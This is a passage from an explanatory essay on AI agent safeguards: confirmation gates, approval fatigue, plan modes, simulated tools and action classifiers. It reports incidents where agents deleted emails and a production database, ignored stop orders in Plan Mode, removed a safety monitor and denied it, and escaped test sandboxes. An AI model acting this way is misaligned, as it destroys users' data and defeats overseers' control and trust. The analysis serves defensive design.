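where:

- p is the chance that the act is not meant,
- d is the chance that the person notices this when asked,
- L is the loss if the act goes ahead anyway,
- c is the cost of interrupting the person.

The rule comes from comparing the average loss with and without asking. Here p is the chance that the act is unmeant, L is the loss it would cause, d is the chance that the person catches it when asked, and c is the loss from asking itself. Without asking, the average loss is p × L. With asking, it is c plus p × (1 − d) × L, because the person approves some unmeant acts by mistake. Asking therefore prevents an average loss of p × d × L, and it is worthwhile when that is more than c.

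The calculation for the designer's agent uses invented figures. It assumes that one invoice in 200 is unintended, that the designer values her time at a dollar a minute, and that each question takes her half a minute.

| | Sending an invoice | Saving a draft |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that the act is not meant | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| d, chance that she notices | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L, loss if it goes ahead | $2,000 (an offended client) | $1 (a minute to delete it) |
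| p × d × L | $8.00 | $0.004 |
| c, cost of asking | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Decision | Ask | Don't ask |

The p in the table is a guess, and a model that has misread a joke can't be relied on to estimate p well. This hardly matters for sending, because asking would be worthwhile even if only one invoice in 3,000 were unintended. The harness can therefore ask before every send without trying to detect jokes. Asking before drafting would be worthwhile only if p were above 0.625, meaning that the designer probably didn't want a draft at all.

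The rule assumes that she never refuses an invoice she wanted to send. It also works with averages, which can make a rare disaster look acceptable to a company that could not survive it. And it compares only two options, asking and acting without asking. If d is close to zero, asking is pointless, but the harness could still block the act or make it easier to reverse, rather than just letting the agent go ahead.

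### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists purchases, sent emails and deleted files among the side effects of a model's actions. The model should keep such effects to a minimum, especially irreversible ones, and prefer steps it can easily undo. If an instruction looks like a mistake or doesn't fit what the user seems to want, the model should lean towards asking before taking any action that could have bad consequences.

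The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. This applies to jokes, since a model that took the designer literally might well bill her client.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires "explicit and specific permission" for some side effects, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares it with the August version. These are effects that burden the user much more than the request implies, and effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The joke invoice would probably need permission on both grounds, because the designer asked only for something to laugh at and the client doesn't know the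 invoice is a joke.

Two of OpenAI's examples show when it wants a model to ask the user before acting. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes one in which an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. In the other, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ordering it immediately and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

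OpenAI also mentions that a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this, but it must not treat its prediction about the user as the user's decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage and sums up the company's position as warning people but letting them be idiots.

The same update moved the principle on side effects from "root" level, which no instruction can override, to "user" level, which the user can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but he cites Claude Opus's opinion that it made no practical difference given what users could already do.

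A user-level rule may be strict enough for most jokes. In the 2025 text, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Context can lift a guideline this way but not a user-level principle, so a pirate scene would allow the agent to swear but not to email the client. An explicit remark such as "do whatever you like, no need to ask" could still lift the principle, even if the user meant it as a joke.

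OpenAI also keeps a root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects and not direct effects. OpenAI wrote it with simulations, training and evaluations in mind, but the same reasoning applies to comedy, because a user who sets up a scene about a furious employee has not told the agent that its delete tool is fake.

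This guidance describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the company admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) presents the advice on side effects as considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly and well. It also states that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product. A developer who wants a tool call to pause for approval every time has to build that into the harness.

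### A lost instruction and a deleted database

Two incidents from 2026 show why the difference matters. Neither involved a joke, but a gate works the same way whatever the reason for an unwanted call.

In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent working on her email. She had told it to wait for her approval before acting. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses often replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary. In this case the summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting her emails in bulk. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) adds that the agent kept deleting them after she told it to stop, and links to a headline that puts the number of deleted emails at 200.

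OpenAI's 2025 text contains almost the same task. A user asks the model to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the model offers to show a list of the newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails so that the user can get them back. Yue's agent had a clearer instruction than the model in this example, but only while that instruction remained in its context.

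An approval check in the harness does not depend on the model's memory. The rule that delete calls need approval is in the program's code or settings, and the program applies it to every call, however much of the conversation the summary leaves out. Lambert, who built a personal assistant that can write to his spending log and notes, argues that instructions in a prompt are weak because "the control and the actor live in the same location".

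A "stop" typed into the chat is also text that the model has to interpret, and in some harnesses it doesn't reach the model until the current step is over. The October 2026 Spec tells OpenAI's models to obey instructions to pause or stop, which should help, but a button that makes the harness end the loop doesn't depend on the model.

A badly designed approval step might not have saved Yue's email either. If she had had to approve 200 deletions one at a time, she could easily have started approving them without looking. A single request listing all 200 emails would have given her a better chance of saving them, particularly if she could remove emails from the list.

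In April, the software company PocketOS lost the database its live service depended on. Its founder said a Cursor agent running Claude Opus had deleted the database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. According to the headline of the report Lambert cites, the deletion took nine seconds, and the agent then confessed to violating every principle it was given. Like Gemini's apology to Anuraag Gupta, the confession came too late to be useful.

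Nobody can read a log and intervene within nine seconds, so a human check would have had to come before the call. The rule strongly favours asking. If losing the database costs $1 million and only one deletion in 100,000 is unintended, then with d at 0.8 asking is still worth $8, the same as for the joke invoice.

An approval step has to cover the call the agent actually makes. Coding agents often have a general tool for running commands, and an approval step on a tool called delete_database would miss a deletion made through the general tool. Asking a person to approve every command would catch it, but they might see a long line of code and overlook the word "delete". It would be better for the cloud provider to hold the request and show the person which database and backups would be deleted. That would work however the agent sent the request.

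The agent must also be unable to switch the gate off. Constantin mentions that OpenAI reported, a week before the new Spec came out, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The new Spec tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, but this too is an instruction to the model. If the harness keeps its settings in a file the agent can edit, the agent can still switch the gate off.

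### When people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them, after seeing too many that didn't matter. In a 2025 text, OpenAI warns that repeated questions about trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". It gives no figures, but the warning is plausible because people often click through cookie notices in the same way.

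In the rule, fatigue lowers d. Suppose the designer's agent saves 100 drafts for every invoice it sends, and the harness asks her about every draft and every invoice. The questions about drafts cost her $50 of time and prevent an expected loss of 40 cents. If they also make her careless and d falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the question about the invoice is worth $3 instead of $8. If d falls to 0.05, that question is worth only the 50 cents it costs.

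The share of requests that people approve can be a misleading sign of fatigue, because a high rate may mean either that people have stopped reading or that the agent usually proposes the right thing. If five calls in 1,000 are unintended, a perfectly attentive user approves the other 995, or 99.5 percent, while a user who never reads anything approves all 1,000.

A better test would measure d directly. Testers could occasionally insert a call that the user clearly doesn't want, such as an invoice to the wrong client, and count how often people refuse it. The harness would have to block the planted call even if the user approved it. Comparing refusal rates on the first and thirtieth days would show whether attention fades. Participants should know that such tests take place, which may make them more careful than usual, so the measured rates would probably be a little too high.

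One remedy is to ask less often. OpenAI's 2025 text suggests agreeing on the limits of a task at the start. In its example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the model confirms the flights, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline in one message before booking anything. OpenAI also proposed recording these limits in fixed fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. A harness can enforce such fields but not an informal agreement in the chat.

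A joke can still fall within the limits. If the user jokes during the booking that the team should stay in a haunted castle, and the agent finds one for $3,000, the harness would allow the booking because the price is within the budget.

Asking only about exceptions, as in the example of the changed bank details, partly solves this. A castle is unusual for a business trip near Canary Wharf, as is a $9,000 charge for emotional damage on a designer's invoice. But either someone has to think of the right exceptions in advance, or a second model has to approve the routine calls, and that model can also make mistakes.

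Approvals can also cover too much. After the tenth question, many people would gladly press "always allow", which would approve invoices that don't exist yet. KIberblick reports that OpenAI's new version tells the model not to treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. A harness could treat approvals the same way, for example by limiting "always allow" to one client, to amounts up to $500, and to the rest of the week.

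### Undo, delays and drafts

The other remedies reduce L. If a person can easily reverse an action, the harness has less need to request approval for it, and the person gives the remaining requests more attention.

Deletion is the easiest act to make reversible. A delete tool can move emails to a trash folder and keep them there for a month. With such a tool, Yue could have restored her emails after stopping the agent. For larger changes, OpenAI's 2025 text recommends backing up the data and doing a trial run before an irreversible step. The backup has to be stored where the agent can't delete it. PocketOS had backups, but the call that deleted its database deleted them too.

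Messages are harder to undo, because a client who has read an invoice will still know what it said. A refund returns the money but may not recover the fees, and a deleted post can survive in screenshots. The sender can apologise, but that only reduces the harm.

With delayed sending, the harness accepts the call but waits, say, ten minutes before sending the message, and shows the designer a notice with a cancel button. She doesn't have to do anything about the invoices she intended. If she would notice three in ten unintended invoices, the delay saves an average of $3 per invoice and takes almost none of her time. A gate saves more if she answers attentively, $7.50 after subtracting the interruption. But if fatigue has cut d to 0.3, the gate saves only $2.50, and the delay is the better choice. The delay doesn't help if she is asleep, and it is unsuitable for anything urgent.

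The harness could also combine a delay with asking. It could delay ordinary invoices and ask only about those that go to a new address or exceed a certain amount, so that the designer sees a question perhaps once a week and has a reason to read it.

With drafts by default, the agent has a tool for saving an invoice but none for sending one. The designer sends real invoices herself, and the joke invoice stays in the folder until she deletes it. This protects her even if the model completely misunderstands her, provided the agent has no other way to reach the client. She also has to open a draft to send it, which probably makes her more likely to read it than a pop-up would.

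The drawback is that she also has to do part of the work for every genuine invoice. This takes little effort for a few invoices a week. But if the agent prepares 100 at the end of each month, she will want to select them all and press "send" once, and the invoice for emotional damage could go out with the other 99.

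## Keeping play and action apart by design

If the designer's agent had had no way to send invoices while she was joking, nobody would have needed to catch the one for emotional damage. Mode separation is a design in which play and action happen in different settings with different tools or permissions. Developers can attempt it in four ways:

1. They can tell the model in its prompt not to act while a certain mode is on.
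2. They can have the harness take away the tools that act, or replace them with simulated ones.
3. They can have one component speak in character and another choose the tool calls.
4. They can require every message to carry a label for its force, such as "request" or "joke".

Few products have a mode for joking, but Tesla's cars come close. In December 2025 the company let the chatbot Grok change the destination in a car's navigation system. Electrek (2025) reports that drivers have to set Grok's personality to "Assistant" to use this feature. The other personalities include a storyteller and one called "unhinged", according to Business Insider's *Tesla drivers can now let Grok navigate and be their 'personal guide'* (2025). A driver who jokingly asks the unhinged one for directions to hell should therefore not get a new route. Neither report explains whether the software withholds the navigation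 tool from the other personalities or only tells the model not to use it.

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the user and the agent discuss a change before the agent makes it. Planning differs from play, but in both, talking about deleting a file must not delete it.

### Plan modes with and without locks

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher examined the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He found that the mode was mostly a short prompt with recurring reminders, which told the model not to edit anything except its plan file. The file-editing tool was still available, though he had assumed that the tools became read-only. When the model left the mode, however, the harness showed the user the plan and asked for approval.

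His description fits late 2025. Anthropic now says that in plan mode some calls go to the developer's own code or a classifier for a decision.

Other plan modes rely on the harness to restrict the agent. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a mode that limits Google's coding agent to a subset of its tools. The agent can read and search files, but it can change only its own plans. Claude Code also lets users set permission rules, which Anthropic says the harness enforces regardless of the prompt. A rule against a whole tool removes it from the model's context. A narrower rule, such as one against a particular deletion command, leaves the tool in context and blocks only the matching calls.

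A mode's name doesn't reveal which design it uses. Devin's *Cascade Modes* lists a Plan mode with all tools enabled and an Ask mode with only search tools, while Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a read-only Plan mode. A mode's restrictions can also be incomplete. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* explains that its mode removes the built-in tools for editing files and running commands, but leaves every tool the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol. If one of those tools sends email, the agent could still send a mock resignation letter to the user's boss.

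### The damage in Cursor's Plan Mode

In December 2025, a user of Cursor posted *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE* (2025) on the company's forum. The user had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to deal with hung processes on a remote machine. According to the post, the agent deleted files, killed unrelated processes and made a mess of a code repository, mostly while in Plan Mode. The case didn't involve a joke, but Plan Mode was meant to keep the agent from taking real actions, as a play mode would be.

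According to the incident report that the user had the agent write, the agent deleted directories it took for stale leftovers, although they were part of the repository, and about 70 files went missing on each of two machines. The user then told it to "get everything into the correct state to run and DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction but kept killing and starting processes. The files on the first machine were restored from the repository, but the second may have lost data from a test in progress.

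The agent may not have been in Plan Mode when it deleted the files. The user wrote that "most" of the damage happened in that mode, and the agent reported only killing and starting processes as breaches of it. The agent also reported adding a feature shortly before the deletion, which suggests that Plan Mode was not yet on. This report is weak evidence, since agents' explanations of their own mistakes are often guesses. Cursor called the problem "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement", but in the same reply asked for a screenshot and for confirmation that the Plan Mode indicator was on. The thread closed without an answer.

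Other reports show that the problem is general. In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, from early 2026, Cursor's staff admitted that the mode did not reliably keep to its read-only limits, especially in long conversations. The user in *Composer 1 agent edits files in Plan Mode* had trouble with only one model, and thought the others "seemed to understand from the prompt" what to do. If a mode's limits hold with some models and not others, they are probably enforced mainly by the prompt.

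*PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)* reproduces the reminder the model received. The reminder prohibited edits "until explicitly instructed", but it also included an instruction to work out what the user wanted, and to "go ahead and do so" if the user wanted the plan carried out. The model therefore had to decide whether a remark was permission to act. Jokes make this difficult, because someone who groans "oh, just delete the whole thing" over a bad plan may not want anything deleted.

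The user in that thread also saw the mode button change from Plan to Agent without touching it. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, an agent created about 50 files while the user was away. It had received an instruction to implement the plan, but the user denied writing that instruction. In its own analysis, the agent suspected that the planning software had generated it. If so, locking the tools would not have helped, because the software would have unlocked them.

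Cursor announced a fix early in 2026, but users reported more unwanted edits in February and March. Its staff later told Carlos_Pineiro, in *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, that an update had fixed the problem. Replying in *Cursor ignores rules and policies* to a report about a version from May 2026, they called a written rule a "soft constraint" that the model can break. They wrote that Plan Mode blocks file changes "at the harness level" until the user clicks "Build". (Cursor became Grok Build that November but kept its harness, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) Blocking file changes is an improvement, but by itself it would not have stopped the agent in December from killing processes.

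### Simulated tools

Taking tools away can spoil a scene. If the user wants to watch a furious employee email the boss, the harness can provide a fake send_email tool. The model calls it as usual, and the harness records the call and returns a result without sending anything, so the scene continues. The record also shows what the agent would have done with the real tool.

The result should read something like "simulated, nothing sent". If it reads "sent", the model may tell the user a week later, in earnest, that the boss has the letter. The harness should show the user the same notice, because the model might leave it out of its reply to keep the scene going.

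A model told that its tools are fake may use them more freely, so the simulation must be cut off from the outside. Anthropic's testers thought they had cut theirs off, but three Claude models reached the systems of real organisations. A simulated mail tool is safest if the program behind it has no password for any mail account.

Users can also wrongly assume that an agent is only simulating its actions. One user ran Cursor's command-line agent with its plan option, expecting a dry run, which would show what the agent would do without doing it. The user asked for a program that prints a greeting. *--plan flag in CLI executes changes instead of planning only* reports that the file hello.js was on the disk afterwards.

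### One prompt for the character and another for its calls

A developer can also keep the tools real but separate the character from them. Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul (2025), in *Talk Less, Call Right*, did this for a competition in which language models played characters in a fantasy game, such as merchants. The characters talked to players and could call functions, for instance to look up an item or equip it. In the basic design, each turn goes like this:

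1. A function-call prompt tells the model to plan calls on behalf of a character. It includes the player's latest line and the items that the player might mean.
2. The model chooses the functions and their arguments, and the software runs them.
3. A dialogue prompt tells the model to be the character. It includes the character's description, the results of the calls, facts about the game world and the conversation so far.
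4. The model writes the character's line.

GPT-4o mini writes the characters' dialogue and chooses the calls, but it uses a separate prompt for each, so a character's outburst should be less likely to become a call.

Ruangtanusak and colleagues compared five sets of prompts on the competition's scoring scale, where higher is better:

| Prompts | Overall | Dialogue with tasks | Dialogue in character |
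|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.519 | 0.442 | 0.597 |
| Basic role | 0.523 | 0.451 | 0.595 |
| Improved role | 0.533 | 0.448 | 0.617 |
| Automatically optimised | 0.538 | 0.464 | 0.613 |
| Rule-based | 0.571 | 0.531 | 0.611 |

The rule-based prompts required the model to call a function before writing any text, make at most one call per turn, use the exact parameter names, and ask the player when a request was ambiguous. These rules produced most of the gain. The table doesn't measure the benefit of separating the two prompts, because the baseline and every version in the competition entry separated them.

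Even the rule-based version made many mistakes. In a separate check, it got the function names exactly right only 31 percent of the time and the arguments 23 percent of the time. With partial credit, the scores were 71 and 64 percent. These percentages are consistent with a test of 13 or 14 cases, so they are rough.

The competitors were also trying to fix characters that talked too much and acted too little, which is a different problem from unwanted action. When a player asked to join a quest, one character replied "Great! You are accepted" but made no function call, like an agent that says "Sending it now!" and sends nothing. With the new rules, the model first called check_basic_info and then told the player the request was confirmed. Judging by its name, that function only looks up the quest, so the player may still not have joined.

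An office agent would need nearly the opposite rules. The game's prompt instructs the model to attempt a call whenever the player mentions an item or quest, and a similar rule could make an agent call the mail tool when a user mentions a mock letter. The agent's planner would also need enough of the conversation to recognise the joke. The baseline planner receives only the latest line, so it would get "ha, send it" without the earlier joking. The rule-based planner receives the whole conversation, but its prompt instructs it to think like a character inside a game, which brings some of the role-play into its planning.

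### Messages that declare their force

Long before language models, programmers built agents that exchanged messages with explicit labels. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, trace the idea to Austin and Searle. The two main standards were KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, and its more formal successor, FIPA-ACL, named after the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Each message has a field called the performative, after Austin's term, which states whether the message informs, requests or commits the sender to something. In simplified form, a buyer's agent might ask a shop's agent for a price like this:

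```
performative:  request
sender:        BuyerAgent
receiver:      ShopAgent
content:       the price of item-66A
```

If each message carries a label stating its purpose, the receiving program doesn't have to infer it. Had Grok's suggested token name reached Bankrbot labeled "proposal", and had Bankrbot acted only on requests, Bankrbot would not have created a token.

The old languages were clear and efficient but rigid. All the agents had to follow a strict protocol and share an ontology, an agreed vocabulary with fixed definitions. The languages worked poorly for anything the designers had not foreseen. A language model can read "Find out how much item 66A costs!" and infer that it is a request. Developers no longer have to design a vocabulary first, and agents can ask each other what an unclear message means.

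Bădică and colleagues also describe drawbacks of this flexibility. The receiver now has to infer the sender's intention from prose, the same prompt can produce different responses, and attackers have more room to hide instructions. Developers could restore some clarity by adding a force label to free-text messages. This would help with accidental misunderstandings between programs, but it would not reliably stop a joke from becoming an action.

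### Labels and permissions

Davidson's argument about signs of sincerity implies that a label the model writes can be part of the joke. A permission the model cannot grant itself also doesn't show whether anyone is serious, but it limits what happens if nobody is. If the harness has taken away send_email, a model playing the furious employee can announce that the boss has authorised everything, and still no email goes out.

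For the same reason, the model must not control the switch between modes. In Gemini CLI, the model enters and leaves plan mode by calling tools. In the version of Claude Code that Ronacher examined, the model could call the tool for leaving, but the user then had to approve the plan. According to Cursor's release notes, *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, agents can ask to switch modes mid-conversation, and users can set certain switches to be approved automatically. A user who does this for the switch from Plan to Agent in effect lets the model make that switch on its own. Automatic approval is much safer for switches from a mode with more tools to one with fewer.

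### Objections to separate modes

People often joke while they work. The designer may make fun of her client while the agent prepares his real invoice, and she won't want to change a setting before each remark. Ronacher objects to modes on similar grounds. He asks why he can't just tell the model to plan with him, and thinks extra controls take away some of the magic of working in ordinary language.

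The best response is to restrict the agent's tools rather than its tone. The designer's agent could read, write and joke at any time, but could send messages only after she turns on the sending tool, perhaps for ten minutes while she deals with a batch of invoices. This is close to a confirmation gate that covers a period instead of a single call. However, a joke made during those ten minutes could still reach the client.

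Some products also separate the conversations. Cursor's *Agent mode* explains that each mode has its own context, so switching modes starts afresh. This stops a comic scene from carrying over into work, but it also removes the evidence that something was a joke. An agent that starts with a clean context and finds a $9,000 invoice for emotional damage among the drafts can't see the conversation in which it was written as a joke. The harness could keep the agent from sending the invoice by saving everything from play in a folder that the sending tool cannot read.

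Users also forget which mode is on. The designer's client may get the invoice if she jokes while sending is on, and she gets paid late if she seriously asks to send it while sending is off. Since the second mistake usually does less harm, each conversation should start with sending off, and permission to send should expire automatically. But someone who has to give notice by midnight could lose a month's rent if the agent only pretends to send the letter.

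A visible indicator helps with both mistakes. In spring 2026, Cursor let users of its command-line agent show the current mode in the status bar. The indicator should follow the permissions the harness is applying, since a display that shows "Plan" while the agent can edit files is worse than no display.

A game character may need to act as well as talk. When an AI agent plays a merchant and sells a sword, for example, the player has to receive it, so a simulated sale isn't enough. The developer can keep the agent's real actions inside the game by giving it a tool that moves swords and coins between game accounts, but no tool for email, files or bank cards.

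Actions inside a game can have real consequences that the developer didn't expect. If players buy coins with real money, the merchant can cost them real money. A character can also destroy a sword that took someone 200 hours to win, which matters even though the sword exists only in the game. Such tool calls need a size limit, a way to undo them or the player's approval, just as they would in an office.

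## Checking each action with a classifier

If the designer jokes while sending is switched on, separate modes no longer protect her client, and a question before every call would soon wear out her attention. An action classifier is software, often a second model, that judges a proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person. With the invoice for emotional damage, it would work roughly like this:

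1. The agent calls send_invoice with the client's address.
2. The harness holds the call and gives it to the classifier, along with part of the conversation.
3. The classifier compares the call with a set of rules and with what the designer asked for.
4. If it allows the call, the harness sends the invoice.
5. If it blocks the call, the harness returns a refusal to the agent, usually with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way or asks the designer.

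Here the safer way could be to save a draft, which is all the joke needed.

Developers disagree about how much of the conversation the classifier should see. The one in Claude Code gets only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the harness removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a call, for instance by writing that the user implicitly approved it. The harness also removes tool results, where attackers can plant instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier got worse at catching agents that went too far. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning.

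The difference could matter when the agent jokes. Suppose it writes "Shall I bill him for the tears as well?" and the designer types "ha, do it". Claude Code's classifier would see her reply and the tool call, but not the joke that explains them. A reviewer like the one in Codex would see the joke, but also anything the agent had written to justify itself.

### Effect and intention

A classifier can judge a tool call by its effect, including who is affected and whether anyone can undo it. It can also check the intention behind the call, based on whether the user authorised it and whether anyone meant it seriously.

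Effects are easier to check, because an outside address or a delete command is usually visible in the call, and a joke doesn't change it. But the same effect can be right in one situation and wrong in another. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested each operation in four situations, two where a policy allowed it and two where it didn't. A filter that looks only for harmful content let through 72 of the 80 forbidden requests. Two of the other seven reviewers, which had the policy and the evidence of permission, judged all 160 test cases correctly.

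*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) makes the same point with a proof. It places each of its 142 tasks in two settings, and in 140 of them the starting text is identical in both. A fixed classifier that reads only this text must give both versions the same answer, so it can be right about at most one. Similarly, anyone who sees only the call can't tell whether the lighthouse letter is the prank from one month or the real notice from the next.

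Anthropic tried a classifier that saw only tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of the versions the company compared, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

A classifier doesn't always need to recognise a joke to tell that an action is unauthorised. The designer asked for a joke invoice but never asked the agent to send it, so the call to send it is unauthorised. Anthropic's rules treat everything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under these rules, "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction, and "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion. The rules work well when a model takes a joke further than the user did, but less well when the user jokingly gives an order, because the order looks like authorisation.

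The companies combine the two approaches. Anthropic's classifier checks a call against its block rules, then looks for exceptions, and finally considers what the user wanted. According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's reviewer approves nominally risky actions if the user explicitly requests them. Claude Code also has "hard denies", which block certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks for them.

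The two judgements can also conflict. Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that it could approve a poorly authorised action because the risk was modest. In one run the reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, and it approved 16 of them, nearly always mentioning that the action was small, limited or reversible. That may be acceptable for a scratch file, but a prank email to one person also looks small and could be approved for the same reason.

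### Auto mode and Auto-review

Anthropic calls its system auto mode and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version extended this to every plan. Actions such as reading files or editing them inside the project skip the classifier. Other calls go through a fast first pass, which returns only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second pass reasons about whatever the first flagged.

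OpenAI's Auto-review checks an action only when it would take Codex outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work without approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex then found a safer way in four cases and stopped for the user's input in three.

Both companies have published error rates from their own tests:

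| System | Test | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| Auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Invented actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review | Invented attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% missed |

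The 52 real actions most resemble an agent emailing a mock letter, since in both cases the agent does more than the user asked. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something in the session as permission. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated that as permission to overwrite the change's history. It could mistake a joking order for permission in the same way.

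Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. The company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one of their permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 prompts, a sign of approval fatigue. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the testers were not risking their own projects. The designer knows she was joking, which would give her an advantage over both the testers and the classifier.

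Classifiers did much worse in a different kind of test by Yang and colleagues, who gave the agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code routine maintenance tasks with loosely worded requests. The classifiers approved 54, 93 and 80 percent, respectively, of the actions that fell outside what the user was entitled to change. But in 132 of the 143 cases, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that some belonged to a colleague.

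More capable models did not reliably fix this. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to do any of the second-stage reviews, and because Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, the misses appeared to fall from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24. Stating the limits in the request worked far better, reducing misses on the same actions to between 8 and 26 percent. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no actions outside them. For a user who wants a mock letter, adding "only show it to me, don't send anything" may well be better protection than a more capable classifier.

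Even with clear limits, a classifier may lack the facts to apply them. Yang and colleagues tested models on cancelled computing jobs, using a common test procedure with the limits stated. The models missed 60 percent of wrongful cancellations when given only the job's number, and 4 percent when also given the tool results that showed whose job it was. A classifier without access to the mail tool's results has the same problem with a call that sends a draft by its ID.

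### An office move and 300 emails

Some mistakes don't show up in any single call. In autumn 2026 a co-founder of the AI startup Plato asked one of OpenAI's Dots to organise an office move. Dots are personal agents that can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Business Insider story, says the co-founder gave the agent access to his email and told it to get the job done. Whenever it asked questions, he told it to manage by itself.

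Over several days, the agent sent about 300 emails to movers, insurers and building managers, sometimes three or four in a row to the same person. It announced every small change. When somebody proposed meeting at nine o'clock, it wrote again to check that this meant Pacific time. One email thread grew so long that the manager of the new building had to start another. The movers complained that they couldn't keep up with the questions, and the founder still had no confirmed mover.

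Nobody was joking in this case. InternetUA notes that, according to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review checks the recipient and content of each email that a Dot sends against the user's instructions and the safety rules. An email asking a mover about the time zone easily passes such a check. The agent also shared needless details about some people with others, which a check of single emails could have caught. The founder's instruction to manage alone would have looked like authorisation for all of these emails.

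Auto-review in Codex does have a limit across calls, but it counts only denials. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, so such a limit would never react to 300 approved emails. OpenAI (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, comes with monitoring that checks whether an agent may have misread its instructions and can pause a conversation for the user to review. It is unclear whether this monitoring was running during the office move.

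A simple counter in the harness would be easier to rely on. For example, it could require the user's approval before the agent sends a third email to the same person in a day. This would also help when an agent takes some jokes literally. If a user says "pester Dave until he answers, ha", each reminder may be polite, but forty of them would bother Dave even if the user was joking.

### When most alarms are false

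Unintended actions are probably rare, so even an accurate classifier is usually wrong when it blocks an action. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 10 of them unintended, and the classifier blocks 1 percent of the intended calls and misses 15 percent of the unintended ones. It would block about 100 intended calls and 8 or 9 unintended ones. The figures in this example are invented, but they are close to the published ones.

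| | Meant | Not meant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99.9 | 8.5 | 108.4 |
| Allowed | 9,890.1 | 1.5 | 9,891.6 |
| Total | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |

Only 8.5 of the 108.4 alarms are right, or about 8 percent. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of calls that are not meant, m is the share of those that the classifier misses, and f is the share of meant calls that it wrongly blocks.

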